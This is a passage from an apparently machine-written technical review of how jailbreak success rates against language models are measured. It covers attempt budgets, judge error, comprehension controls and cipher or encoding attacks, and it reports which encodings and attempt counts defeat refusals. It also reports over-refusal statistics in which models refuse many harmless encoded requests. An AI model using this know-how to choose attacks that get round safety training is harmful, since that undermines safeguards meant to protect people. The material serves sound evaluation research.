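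### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the probabilities the rates estimate be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate measure its probability accurately. They draw a parallel with medicine, where nobody would prefer a new treatment just because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

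Their main example is a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates against Llama 2 13B of 89% for a new method and 31% for an established attack based on numerical optimisation. The new method left the requests unchanged and sampled eight replies under each of 49 decoding settings. An automatic scorer then picked the most promising of the 392 replies, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. The older attack got only one reply per request, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

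Chouldechova and colleagues then ran a similar experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings. But the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose with randomness, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one. They concluded that the apparent advantage came from combining many attempts with settings that made replies more varied.

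A jailbreak measurement can be invalid before anyone runs an attack if the test requests are poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another study that used 160 supposedly harmful requests, of which between 31% and 52% succeeded without any attack, depending on the model. They checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy those requests were meant to test. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case, while seven requests were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such a list is therefore weak evidence about a model's safety.

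### The attempt budget

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.95²⁵) of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. The number of attempts allowed can therefore change which attack looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared an attack that repeatedly rephrased the request, using up to 25 replies, with one that used a fictional scenario and a single reply. Against Vicuna, the rephrasing attack led by 32 percentage points, but it trailed by 50 when both attacks were limited to five replies. The researchers had also reduced the number of separate searches that the rephrasing attack ran, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

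The 72% figure assumes that every request has the same 5% chance. Suppose instead that half the requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 5%, but after 25 attempts the success rate is

½ × (1 − 0.9²⁵) ≈ 46%.

Variation between requests always lowers the result, because extra attempts go to requests that have already succeeded or never will. An evaluator who puts an average rate into the formula will overestimate success when more attempts are allowed.

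If the evaluator has saved every attempt, there is no need for the formula at budgets up to the number collected. For a request with H successes in G attempts, the chance that N of those attempts, drawn at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(G − H, N)/C(G, N),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. One success in 25 attempts gives 20% at a budget of five. Averaging over requests gives a success rate that the evaluator can fairly compare with a study that allowed five attempts, provided the two studies agree on everything else.

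### Why attempts are not independent coin tosses

Predicting success beyond the number of attempts collected requires a model of how requests differ. Earlier researchers had described the share of requests for which all N attempts fail as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in N divides the share by the same factor. *The Great Pretender* (2026) summarises a method by Feng and colleagues that predicts success at 1,000 attempts from 100. The method assumes that the chance of success per attempt, p, follows a beta distribution across requests. Near zero, the density of that distribution is proportional to pᵏ⁻¹ for some k, so the share of requests for which every attempt fails falls in proportion to N⁻ᵏ.

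Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed exponent. The paper studies attacks that change a request slightly at random and try again, and it borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps by crossing energy barriers. The chance of a harmful reply is

p = exp(−A − E/T),

with a maximum of 1. Here A is a barrier that belongs to the request, E is an additional barrier that differs between random variations of it, and T is the temperature. Across requests, A follows a normal distribution. Within a request, E follows an exponential distribution whose rate also differs between requests. Five numbers describe a target: the mean and spread of A, the mean and spread of the logarithm of that rate, and the correlation between the two.

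Several replies to the same variation share the same E, so they tend to fail together. Suppose half of all variations have a 10% chance of success per reply and the other half have none. Ten replies to a single variation then include at least one success 33% of the time, compared with 40% for one reply to each of ten variations. Reporting that an attack had "ten attempts" is therefore incomplete without the number of variations.

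The model also changes the results expected at large attempt budgets. When a request's success probability is averaged over variations, its logarithm is roughly normally distributed across requests. This makes extremely resistant requests rarer than under a beta distribution, so as attempts increase, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls increasingly faster than a power law. For Qwen2.5-7B, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000.

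Biroli fitted the five numbers for two Qwen2.5 models using 400 requests, 100 variations of each request and 300 replies to each variation. Biroli then used the fits to predict the results of a separate run with 10,000 variations and one reply to each. For both models, the predicted share of requests that the model still resisted was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The beta method was off by factors of about 1.6 and 1.9.

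Other researchers had reported that the power law becomes an exponential decline at large budgets. Biroli attributes this to short lists of requests. Eventually only the hardest request on the list still matters. If each attempt at it succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. With 400 requests, the exponential decline began after only about 100 attempts for Qwen2.5-3B under one judge.

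The tests covered language models of up to 9 billion parameters and two kinds of random variation, and the model does not describe attacks that learn from earlier replies. One lesson for data collection still applies fairly generally. Two targets with the same success rate on one attempt may differ greatly after a thousand, so evaluators should report success rates for several numbers of attempts.

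### What judges count as success

Early judges often counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Some later judges ask a language model for a single yes-or-no verdict, which can still give credit to a willing but useless answer. The judge from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* grades the answer instead. It decides whether the target refused and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

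(1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2)/8,

where refusal is 1 or 0. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply that gets the lowest rating on both scales. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, which counts as a success if the threshold is 0.5. A graded judge can still be fooled, because a convincing answer may be wrong. Model C, which confidently named a character from a different novel, could score quite well.

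*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* compares six judges with human labels. On 400 replies that included refusals, JADES, which splits a request into parts and scores each one, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, and StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time. On a harder set of 330 replies without refusals, a judge that gives a single verdict agreed 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were real successes. The comparison favours structured scoring, but the developers of JADES also created the first set of labels.

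*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It collected 6,642 human labels for attacks on four models and found that judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the study labelled only replies that a first judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals that make judges look accurate elsewhere. The labels also reflected whether the target complied, even if its answer would not have worked. High agreement on a mixed set of replies is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate on the doubtful cases that decide a success rate.

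Using several judges reduces some errors. In one demonstration in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), combining three judges with three wordings of their instructions cut the standard error of a safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding more wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the judges share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request but were consistently wrong.

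False positives matter more when each request gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, 25 safe replies have a 22% chance of producing at least one false success. Biroli had two judges score the same replies from Qwen2.5-3B, and humans checked a sample of the flagged replies. The first judge flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, and 14% of its checked flags were correct. The second flagged 0.3%, and 79% of its checked flags were correct. For the 20 most resistant requests, only 2 of the 97 replies that only the first judge flagged were harmful. An evaluator using the first judge would have concluded that every request eventually succeeds, even though nearly all the successes on the hardest requests were errors.

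### How a judge can create a trend

Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for a single attempt:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of other replies that it flags. In their example, two targets both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The measured rates differ because the judge misses more harmful answers from the first target and wrongly flags more replies from the second, so equal accuracy isn't enough to make results comparable.

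If a judge's error rates change with the target's capability, they can look like a scaling trend. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that replies from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. The table shows four hypothetical targets, all with a true success rate of 10%, and a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers from each. The weaker the target, the more often the judge mistakes its confused replies for harmful ones. The last column shows the results of correcting every measured rate with the judge's average false positive rate of 10%.

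| Target | True rate | False positive rate | Measured rate | Rate after average correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10% | 20% | 27.0% | 21.3% |
| Second weakest | 10% | 12% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| Second strongest | 10% | 6% | 14.4% | 5.5% |
| Strongest | 10% | 2% | 10.8% | 1.0% |

The measured rate falls by more than half, or about 1.1 on the log-odds scale, although the targets are equally vulnerable. If all four targets understood the attack, the two-step model would attribute this drop to robustness rising with capability and estimate a positive g when the true value is zero. A judge that misclassified the detailed safe answers of stronger models as harmful would produce the opposite trend, and one that made this error most often on mid-capability models would produce a peak.

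The average correction makes things worse. It uses the formula

true rate = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR),

which is right only if the error rates belong to the target in question. With each target's own false positive rate, it gives 10% every time. The evaluator therefore needs human labels for every target, and preferably for every attack on it.

Those labels must include replies that the judge passed as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful, which removes false successes but cannot recover missed ones. In Biroli's check, 3 of 96 replies that both judges had passed were harmful. If the same 3% held across the roughly 3.8 million replies they passed, the judges would have missed about 120,000 harmful replies, about four times as many as they correctly flagged. The sample is small, so the true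 share could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

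## Checking whether the model understood the request

The two-step model needs a measure of comprehension, u, that does not depend on refusals, because a target may refuse text it cannot read.

### Three controls

In a decoding test, texts are encoded as they would be in the attack, and the target is asked to restate them plainly. The share it restates correctly is its decoding score, which serves as an estimate of u.

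The benign arm sends harmless requests through the same attack as the harmful ones. Each harmless request should match a harmful one in topic, so that the target cannot separate the two sets by subject alone. The evaluator then calculates

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests.

In a test that uses only harmful requests, a target that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones looks as safe as a target that refuses 90% of both. The first has a harm gap of +0.80, and the second has a harm gap of 0.

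The wrapper control is for attacks that surround the encoded request with explanatory text. The evaluator sends the same wrapper around the unencoded request. Any change in the model's response compared with the bare request comes from the wrapper, and any further change under the full attack comes from the encoding.

Wei and colleagues sent one harmless question through each attack, which served as a simple benign arm. Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers under the popular role-play attacks, but it also refused the harmless question under them. Its perfect score may therefore reflect a tendency to refuse role play as much as recognition of harm. One question is too few to estimate a refusal rate, and the practice did not become common. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the request and found only one that reported how often targets wrongly refused harmless requests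 transformed in the same way.

### Four models under one encoding

Zhang and colleagues ran the missing comparison on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then encoded with look-alike characters. A language model judged which replies were refusals.

| Target model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmful refused, encoded | Harmless refused, plain | Harmless refused, encoded | Harm gap, plain | Harm gap, encoded |
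|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | +0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | +0.81 | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | +0.79 | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | +0.37 | +0.28 |

Refusal of harmful requests differs by up to 0.57 between models in plain text, but by at most 0.08 under the encoding. Four identical models would typically differ by about 0.04 at this sample size, so some real difference probably remains, but it is too small to rank the models reliably. For harmless requests, the largest difference in refusal instead grows from 0.15 in plain text to 0.69 under the encoding.

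Llama refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, while Qwen kept the largest gap between its refusal rates for the two. A benchmark that sent only harmful requests would still rank Llama first and Qwen joint last.

All four models scored between 88% and 98% on the decoding test for this encoding, so Llama could read nearly all the requests it refused. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether refusing them is bad behaviour, since few legitimate users write this way, and an attacker gets nothing from Llama in either case. But Llama's near-perfect refusal did not carry over to another encoding that it could read, which limits what an evaluator can predict. Under this second encoding, based on unusual lettering, Llama decoded everything and refused only 59% of harmful requests, along with 41% of harmless ones.

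The benign arm also showed an improvement that was not visible in the harmful requests. Tülu's developers published the model at three stages of training: after training on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. From the first stage to the last, refusal of harmful encoded requests fell from 0.99 to 0.94, which could be chance. Refusal of harmless encoded requests fell from 0.79 to 0.48. The harm gap under the encoding therefore rose from +0.20 to +0.46, with a 95% interval for the increase of 0.14 to 0.38. The gap in plain text rose by almost the same amount, from +0.55 to +0.80, so training improved behaviour under the encoding without bringing it closer to behaviour in plain text.

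These results come from small models and mostly from one encoding. The models refused close to 100% of harmful encoded requests, so a model that also refused most harmless ones could show only a small gap between the two refusal rates. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the encoding had made the models treat harmful and harmless requests alike or had simply raised both refusal rates towards 100%.

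### When the target can read nothing

Mistral refused every request under the second encoding, including the harmless ones, so a benchmark of harmful requests would have given it a perfect score. Its decoding score was 0, which means it could not read the requests. Llama's refusal rates under the look-alike encoding were almost identical, but Llama had read the requests and refused them because of their format. Only the decoding test distinguishes the two cases.

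Zhang and colleagues report no harm gap for such a cell, because refusals of unreadable text contain no information about how the target treats harmful requests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped Llama-3.1-8B from a test because the model could not decode the encoding, and left out another encoding that none of its models could decode. Leaving out these cells makes sense in a study of why models comply, but an evaluator fitting the two-step model should keep them, because a decoding score near 0 helps to estimate the encoding's decoding demand, d. The evaluator should still exclude them from estimates of attack strength and robustness, because they contain no information about either.

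### Separating the wrapper from the encoding

Zhang and colleagues added the wrapper control in a separate run. The last two columns show how much of the loss in each model's harm gap appeared with the wrapper and how much appeared with the encoded characters.

| Target model | Gap, plain | Gap, wrapper only | Gap, wrapper and encoding | Lost to wrapper | Lost to encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
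| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

Even without encoding, the wrapper removed most of Llama's harm gap by raising its refusal of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. The wrapper had little effect on Qwen, which lost its gap when the requests were encoded. An evaluator who compared only plain and encoded requests would have attributed both losses to the encoding.

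A smaller harm gap can mean that the target has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or just that it has become more willing to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless requests refused, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(98%) ≈ 2. Then

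discriminability = z(H) − z(F),

willingness to refuse = ½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

A target that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a discriminability of 2 and a harm gap of +0.68. If it becomes more cautious and refuses 98% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones, its discriminability is still 2, but its harm gap falls to +0.48.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied this method to 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt. The kind of prompt affected willingness to refuse much more than discriminability (effect sizes of 0.29 and 0.08). More explicit instructions made models refuse more but did not detectably improve discriminability. A small language model produced the labels, and one human rater agreed with only 69% of a sample.

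Llama's discriminability, calculated with Gupta and Tanwisuth's correction for rates near 100%, fell from about 2.7 in plain text to about 1.2 with the wrapper alone. The second figure is imprecise, because one more refused harmful request would have raised it to about 1.6, but extra caution is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

### Measurement errors that look like safety

Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects in their measurements, six of which made models look safer than the evidence justified. Two of the defects were missing controls, because the study initially had neither a plain-text baseline nor a benign arm. A 0.99 refusal rate on harmless requests is alarming if the baseline is 0.10 but unremarkable if it is 0.95.

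Another defect was that the refusal judge, following its instructions, classified replies that only repeated the encoded text as refusals in all 1,500 test cases. The researchers then recalculated each harm gap without such replies and rejected any result that moved by more than its margin of error. A further defect was that they had called this check essential but had never run it on the comparison of training stages. When they did, four of the nine encoded results failed. The results for the look-alike encoding passed at every stage.

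The remaining two concerned comprehension. The software recorded some missing measurements as failures to decode, and a strict matching rule counted almost perfect restatements as failures. Correcting the rule changed 328 results from "could not decode" to "decoded". In the two-step model, the matching error would make a target look less safe, because u would be too small and dividing the success rate by it would overstate compliance.

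One defect, by contrast, would have overstated attack success. A judge meant to detect successful jailbreaks flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless requests in plain text, so Zhang and colleagues reported no attack success rates. They suggest that errors that make a model look safe are more likely to go unnoticed, because broken tests tend to show no successful attacks and few people look for a bug behind a reassuring result.

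### A case that misunderstanding cannot explain

The controls so far have mostly identified refusals that were less meaningful than they looked, but controls can also rule out misunderstanding as the reason for a change in attack success. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) turned 100 harmful and 100 matched harmless requests into speech and played them to nine models that accept audio. Some recordings used one of five European languages throughout, and others mixed two languages within a sentence. A judge sorted the replies to harmful requests into refusals, off-topic deflections and jailbreaks.

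| Average over nine models, per cent | One language | Two non-English languages mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests carried out | 70.9 | 55.7 |
| Harmless requests deflected | 4.6 | 16.7 |
| Harmless requests refused | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| Harmful requests refused | 81.54 | 69.76 |
| Jailbreak success | 16.39 | 20.92 |

The models carried out fewer harmless requests in mixed speech and went off topic more often, which suggests that they understood less. That alone should have lowered jailbreak success, but it rose in eight of the nine models. Those eight must have complied more often with the harmful requests they did understand, by enough to outweigh the loss of comprehension.

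The two-step model gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. If we count every harmless request that a model did not deflect as understood, average comprehension fell from 95.4% to 83.3%. Dividing jailbreak success by these figures gives compliance rates of 17% and 25%. If we instead count only the harmless requests that models carried out, the compliance rates are 23% and 38%. Neither count measures u exactly, because models refuse some harmless requests that they understand, but compliance rises under both.

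The harm gap fell from about +0.57 to +0.42 because the refusal rate for harmful requests fell, whereas in the work of Zhang and colleagues the gap fell because the refusal rate for harmless requests rose. Refusing fewer harmful requests is more dangerous, so evaluators should always report both refusal rates along with the gap.

SALMoNN was the exception. Its jailbreak success rate fell from 24.80% to 10.67%, but the share of harmless requests it carried out fell almost in proportion, from 27.6% to 12.7%. Poorer comprehension could therefore account for most of the apparent gain in safety.

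The judge is the weakest part of the argument. Its labels matched human labels 85.0% of the time overall but only 76.7% on mixed speech, mostly because they differed on whether a reply was a deflection or a jailbreak. Correcting both success rates with the judge's overall error rates gives about 14.9% and 19.3%, so the increase remains. But part of the increase could still be due to the judge mislabelling deflections as jailbreaks more often in mixed speech.

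### From three scores to a diagnosis

Together, the decoding score and the two refusal rates distinguish most of the cases that look the same in a single success rate. "High" and "low" refusal should be relative to the same target's plain-text rates where possible. With 100 requests per cell, Zhang and colleagues do not distinguish between values that differ by less than roughly 0.15.

| Decoding score | Harmful refusal | Harmless refusal | Diagnosis | Example |
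|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Understands and refuses because of harm | Qwen, look-alike encoding |
| High | High | High | Understands but refuses the format | Llama, look-alike encoding |
| High | Low | Low | Understands and seldom refuses | Mistral, plain text |
| High | Low | High | Probably an error in labels or matching | |
| Low | High | High | Cannot read the request and refuses anyway | Mistral, second encoding |
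| Low | Low | Low | Cannot read the request and guesses, repeats it or goes off topic | GPT-3.5 Turbo, text encoding |
| Low | High | Low | Probably understands more than the decoding test shows | |

If the evaluator concludes that the target refuses the format, the next step is the wrapper control, which shows whether the wrapper or the encoding causes the refusals. If the target understands the requests and seldom refuses, the evaluator still needs a judge to check whether its answers are harmful. Intermediate decoding scores don't need a separate diagnosis because the two-step model can use them directly as values of u.

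### What the controls can get wrong

A model's accuracy at decoding harmless text may not predict its accuracy on harmful text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 model decoded a simple cipher with 92% accuracy when the hidden text was highly predictable and 47% when it was highly improbable. Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time. Dividing by 92% gives an estimated compliance rate of 33%, but dividing by 47% gives 64%. The test sentences should therefore resemble the harmful requests in length and vocabulary.

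Decoding the harmful requests avoids this mismatch, but a target may refuse to restate them and so appear not to understand. Zhang and colleagues tested decoding on both harmful and harmless requests. In six of the seven model-encoding pairs where the model could read the encoding, the two scores differed by no more than 2 percentage points. The exception was Tülu, which decoded 88% of harmful requests and 78% of harmless ones under the look-alike encoding. Even a perfect score shows only that a target can decode text when told to, and the target might not do so when told to answer.

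A refusal is also poor evidence of what the target understood. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate patterns in models' internal activity for harmfulness and refusal. Strengthening the refusal pattern tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful. So a target can refuse a request that it read correctly and judged harmless. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect harm in the internal activity of their four models, but withdrew the result after finding that they had trained and tested their detector on the same requests. Researchers therefore need to test comprehension of each request separately from refusal, as Nawal and colleagues did in their comparison of languages.

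The attack itself affects which requests a target understands, so comparing compliance on only those requests can be misleading. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns against conditioning on anything that the treatment has changed, because the groups being compared may no longer be alike.

Suppose half of the requests use common words and half use rare ones. In any format, a target model complies with 10% of the common-word requests it understands and 50% of the rare-word requests it understands. In plain text it understands every request and complies with 30% of them. Under an encoding it can read only the common words, so it complies with 10% of the requests it understands. The target complies with common-word requests at the same rate in both formats, but the drop from 30% to 10% makes it look more robust under the encoding.

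The same bias affects comparisons between targets. A weak target that reads only the common words would seem more robust than a strong one that reads everything, even if both would comply equally often with each request, so robustness would appear to fall as capability rises. Comparing only requests that the target understood in both formats, or that both targets understood, removes the distortion, but the result applies only to the easier requests.

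Comprehension tests are also imperfect. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, study the same problem in survey experiments, where researchers often discard people who fail a check. In one experiment, the pass rate was about 82% on each of three comprehension questions, but only 66% of participants passed all three. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66% had understood the material. Their method needs at least three checks whose errors are independent given a participant's true comprehension.

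An evaluator could ask a target model to restate a text, answer a question about it and choose the correct paraphrase. But a model that refuses to engage with encoded text might fail all three tests despite understanding it. Its errors would then not be independent, and the method would underestimate comprehension.

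## How attack success changes with harder encodings and stronger models

Once researchers measure comprehension separately, they can check whether encoded attacks succeed more often as models get better at reading the encodings. They can make the encoding harder for a fixed model, or test stronger models on a fixed encoding. These designs measure different effects, but papers sometimes use results from one to support claims about the other.

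### A cipher study from 2023

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, sent GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 encoded requests in English and Chinese, covering eleven kinds of harm. GPT-4 also judged the replies. With the most effective English encoding, an average of 23.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies and 72.1% of GPT-4's were unsafe. With the most effective Chinese encoding, the figures were 17.4% and 45.2%. The researchers concluded that more powerful models respond less safely to ciphers.

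They also measured a proxy for comprehension. For requests about crime, people read 50 replies per encoding and marked each as valid if it was natural and relevant. Safe replies could count as valid, since every reply to the plain requests was valid and none was unsafe. Dividing the unsafe share by the valid share therefore gives a rough compliance rate for requests that the model understood. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the encodings that both models could read.

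| Prompt (requests about crime) | GPT-3.5 Turbo: valid | Unsafe | Unsafe ÷ valid | GPT-4: valid | Unsafe | Unsafe ÷ valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English character code | 48 | 37.2 | 78 | 100 | 68.3 | 68 |
| Chinese character code A | 52 | 39.2 | 75 | 98 | 46.2 | 47 |
| Chinese character code B | 72 | 26.6 | 37 | 98 | 10.7 | 11 |
| Similar surrounding text, no encoding, English | 100 | 38.2 | 38 | 96 | 70.9 | 74 |
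| Similar surrounding text, no encoding, Chinese | 100 | 35.7 | 36 | 100 | 53.3 | 53 |

Under all three character codes, GPT-4 understood more requests than GPT-3.5 Turbo but seems to have complied with a smaller share of those it understood. The English difference could be chance, because a valid share based on 50 replies has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but the Chinese differences are too large for that. GPT-4 could also read two English ciphers that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not use, and 55.3% and 73.4% of its replies under them were unsafe. Better comprehension can therefore account for all of GPT-4's extra failures under encodings on requests about crime.

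The averages over all eleven kinds of harm are less favourable to GPT-4. If each model understood other requests as often as it understood requests about crime, compliance under the English code would be about 49% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72% for GPT-4. Better comprehension alone would then double the rate of unsafe replies, and higher compliance would bring the increase to threefold. The study checked validity only for crime, so this split is a guess.

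The last two rows of the table are harder to explain by decoding ability. These prompts left the request in ordinary language, and both models understood nearly all of them, yet in English GPT-4 gave unsafe replies almost twice as often as the other model. Yuan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's failures partly to its better instruction following, which fits the competing objectives described by Wei and colleagues. Some of a cipher's apparent effect may come from the text around it, as the wrapper control also showed for Llama.

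### Encodings of adjustable difficulty

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues found that made-up ciphers absent from the training data did not work. Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, reported that newer models could learn unfamiliar encodings. This let the researchers adjust the difficulty, which they graded mainly by how many letters an encoding changed, from none to all 26.

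They tested Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini on 35 harmful requests at different levels of difficulty, with six attempts per request. A language model flagged harmful replies and people removed the false positives. Another automated check looked for three kinds of failure:

- incoherent replies, such as a few words repeated over and over
- unhelpful replies, which are short and usually repeat the request with a generic offer of help
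- canned refusals, which open with a stock apology

With easy encodings, the two models could read the requests and often refused them. As the encodings became harder, refusals disappeared and attack success rose. With still harder encodings, incoherent and unhelpful replies became much more common and attack success fell to zero. An evaluator who looked only at refusals would call these two models completely unsafe at that point, but Mistral perfectly safe because it refused the requests it could not read.

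The two-step model produces this pattern if harder encodings are also stronger attacks. Suppose that

s = s₀ + λ · d,

where λ is how much attack strength increases with each unit of decoding demand. For a fixed target, the slope of log P with respect to d is

b · λ · (1 − v) − a(1 − u).

If λ is positive, success rises with difficulty at first and then falls, peaking where a(1 − u) = b · λ · (1 − v). This is the earlier peak condition with λ in place of g. A peak in difficulty does not imply a peak in capability, because λ describes how encodings differ and g describes how models differ.

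As an example, the next table gives the probability of a harmful answer when a = 2, b = 1, s₀ = 0 and λ = 1.5.

| Decoding demand d | Weaker target (c = 2, θ = 2) | Stronger, equally robust (c = 3, θ = 2) | Stronger, more robust (c = 3, θ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

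In every column, attack success rises and then falls as the encodings get harder. The stronger target with the same robustness as the weaker one is at least as vulnerable at every level of difficulty. The more robust target resists the easier encodings better than the weaker target does, but it is more vulnerable to the harder ones.

An attacker who can choose the difficulty will use the encoding that works best on each target. The highest success rate is then about 0.41 for the weaker target and 0.50 for the more robust one. In general, this maximum rises with capability if λ is greater than g and falls if λ is smaller. A developer can therefore make each new model safer against every encoding in a test set, while an attacker who switches to harder encodings succeeds more often than before.

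### What the quadratic fits measure

Huang and colleagues also plotted attack success against scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted a quadratic curve for each model. For the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, success first rose with the MMLU score and then fell. This appears to show directly that vulnerability peaks at a moderate level of capability.

However, the MMLU scores come from questions encoded in the same ways as the attack. A low score means the encoding was hard enough to remove most of the model's usual ability, and a high score means it was close to plain text. Each curve therefore describes one model at different levels of difficulty. General capability, c, is the model's ordinary score and stays the same along the curve. A quadratic can bend even when the data only level off, so the formal tests of shape that come later are needed to show that success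 falls.

The Gemini models were an exception, because attack success against them kept rising as the encodings got easier, with no turning point. The two-step model would produce this if λ were close to zero for those models, so that an encoding mostly made requests harder to read without making refusal less likely. The turning point might also lie at easier settings than the study tried. Huang and colleagues don't say which explanation is right.

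### Did stronger models do worse?

Huang and colleagues report that, within each family, the more capable model had the higher peak in attack success. That comparison used the 35 requests and six attempts. The results were more mixed on two larger sets of requests, HarmBench and a 50-request subset of AdvBench.

| Target model | HarmBench success (320 requests) | Attempts | AdvBench success (50 requests) | Attempts |
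|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 | 92% | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 | 94% | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 | 94% | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 36 | 88% | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 | 66% | 39 |

On HarmBench, Opus did better than the less capable Haiku, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini. Only the change from Opus to 3.5 Sonnet is in the claimed direction.

Haiku faced a different type of encoding from the other two Claude models, so its result is not directly comparable with theirs. Opus and 3.5 Sonnet faced the same settings and the same number of attempts. Their difference of 8.2 percentage points is about 2.7 standard errors, which makes it the best evidence in this table for the claim. The two GPT models shared an encoding setting, and GPT-4o resisted better even though the attacker had four more attempts per request. However, the difference of 5.0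 points is only about 1.3 standard errors and could be chance.

The AdvBench results partly support both sides. The attack reached 94% success with 6 attempts against Opus and 9 against 3.5 Sonnet, while 21 attempts against Haiku gave 92%. But success against GPT-4o was 22 points lower than against GPT-4o-mini, and the difference in attempts is probably too small to explain the gap. The researchers describe the version of GPT-4o they tested as having stronger safety tuning than an early release. Extra safety tuning by a developer could easily outweigh the effect of capability.

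The researchers set each attempt budget at roughly the point where success levelled off, and they searched for good settings more thoroughly on the cheaper models. More thorough searches on the expensive models might have raised their success rates. The claim that this attack gets stronger with scale therefore holds for one well-matched Claude comparison and fails for the GPT pair. The results are stronger evidence that capable models remain vulnerable than that capability increases vulnerability.

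### Comparing decoding with attack success

*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly by recording both decoding success and attack success for the same four models, using 50 harmful requests and a language model as judge. The plain-text baseline below nudged the models to comply but used no encoding. The two-layer cipher is the one out of twelve that worked best on GPT-4o. All figures are percentages.

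| Target model | Plain-text baseline: success | Well-known encoding: decoded / success | One-layer cipher: decoded / success | Two-layer cipher: decoded / success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 100 / 10 | 98 / 40 | 92 / 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8 | 86 / 46 | 92 / 66 | 2 / 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 | 78 / 44 | 82 / 54 | 8 / 46 |
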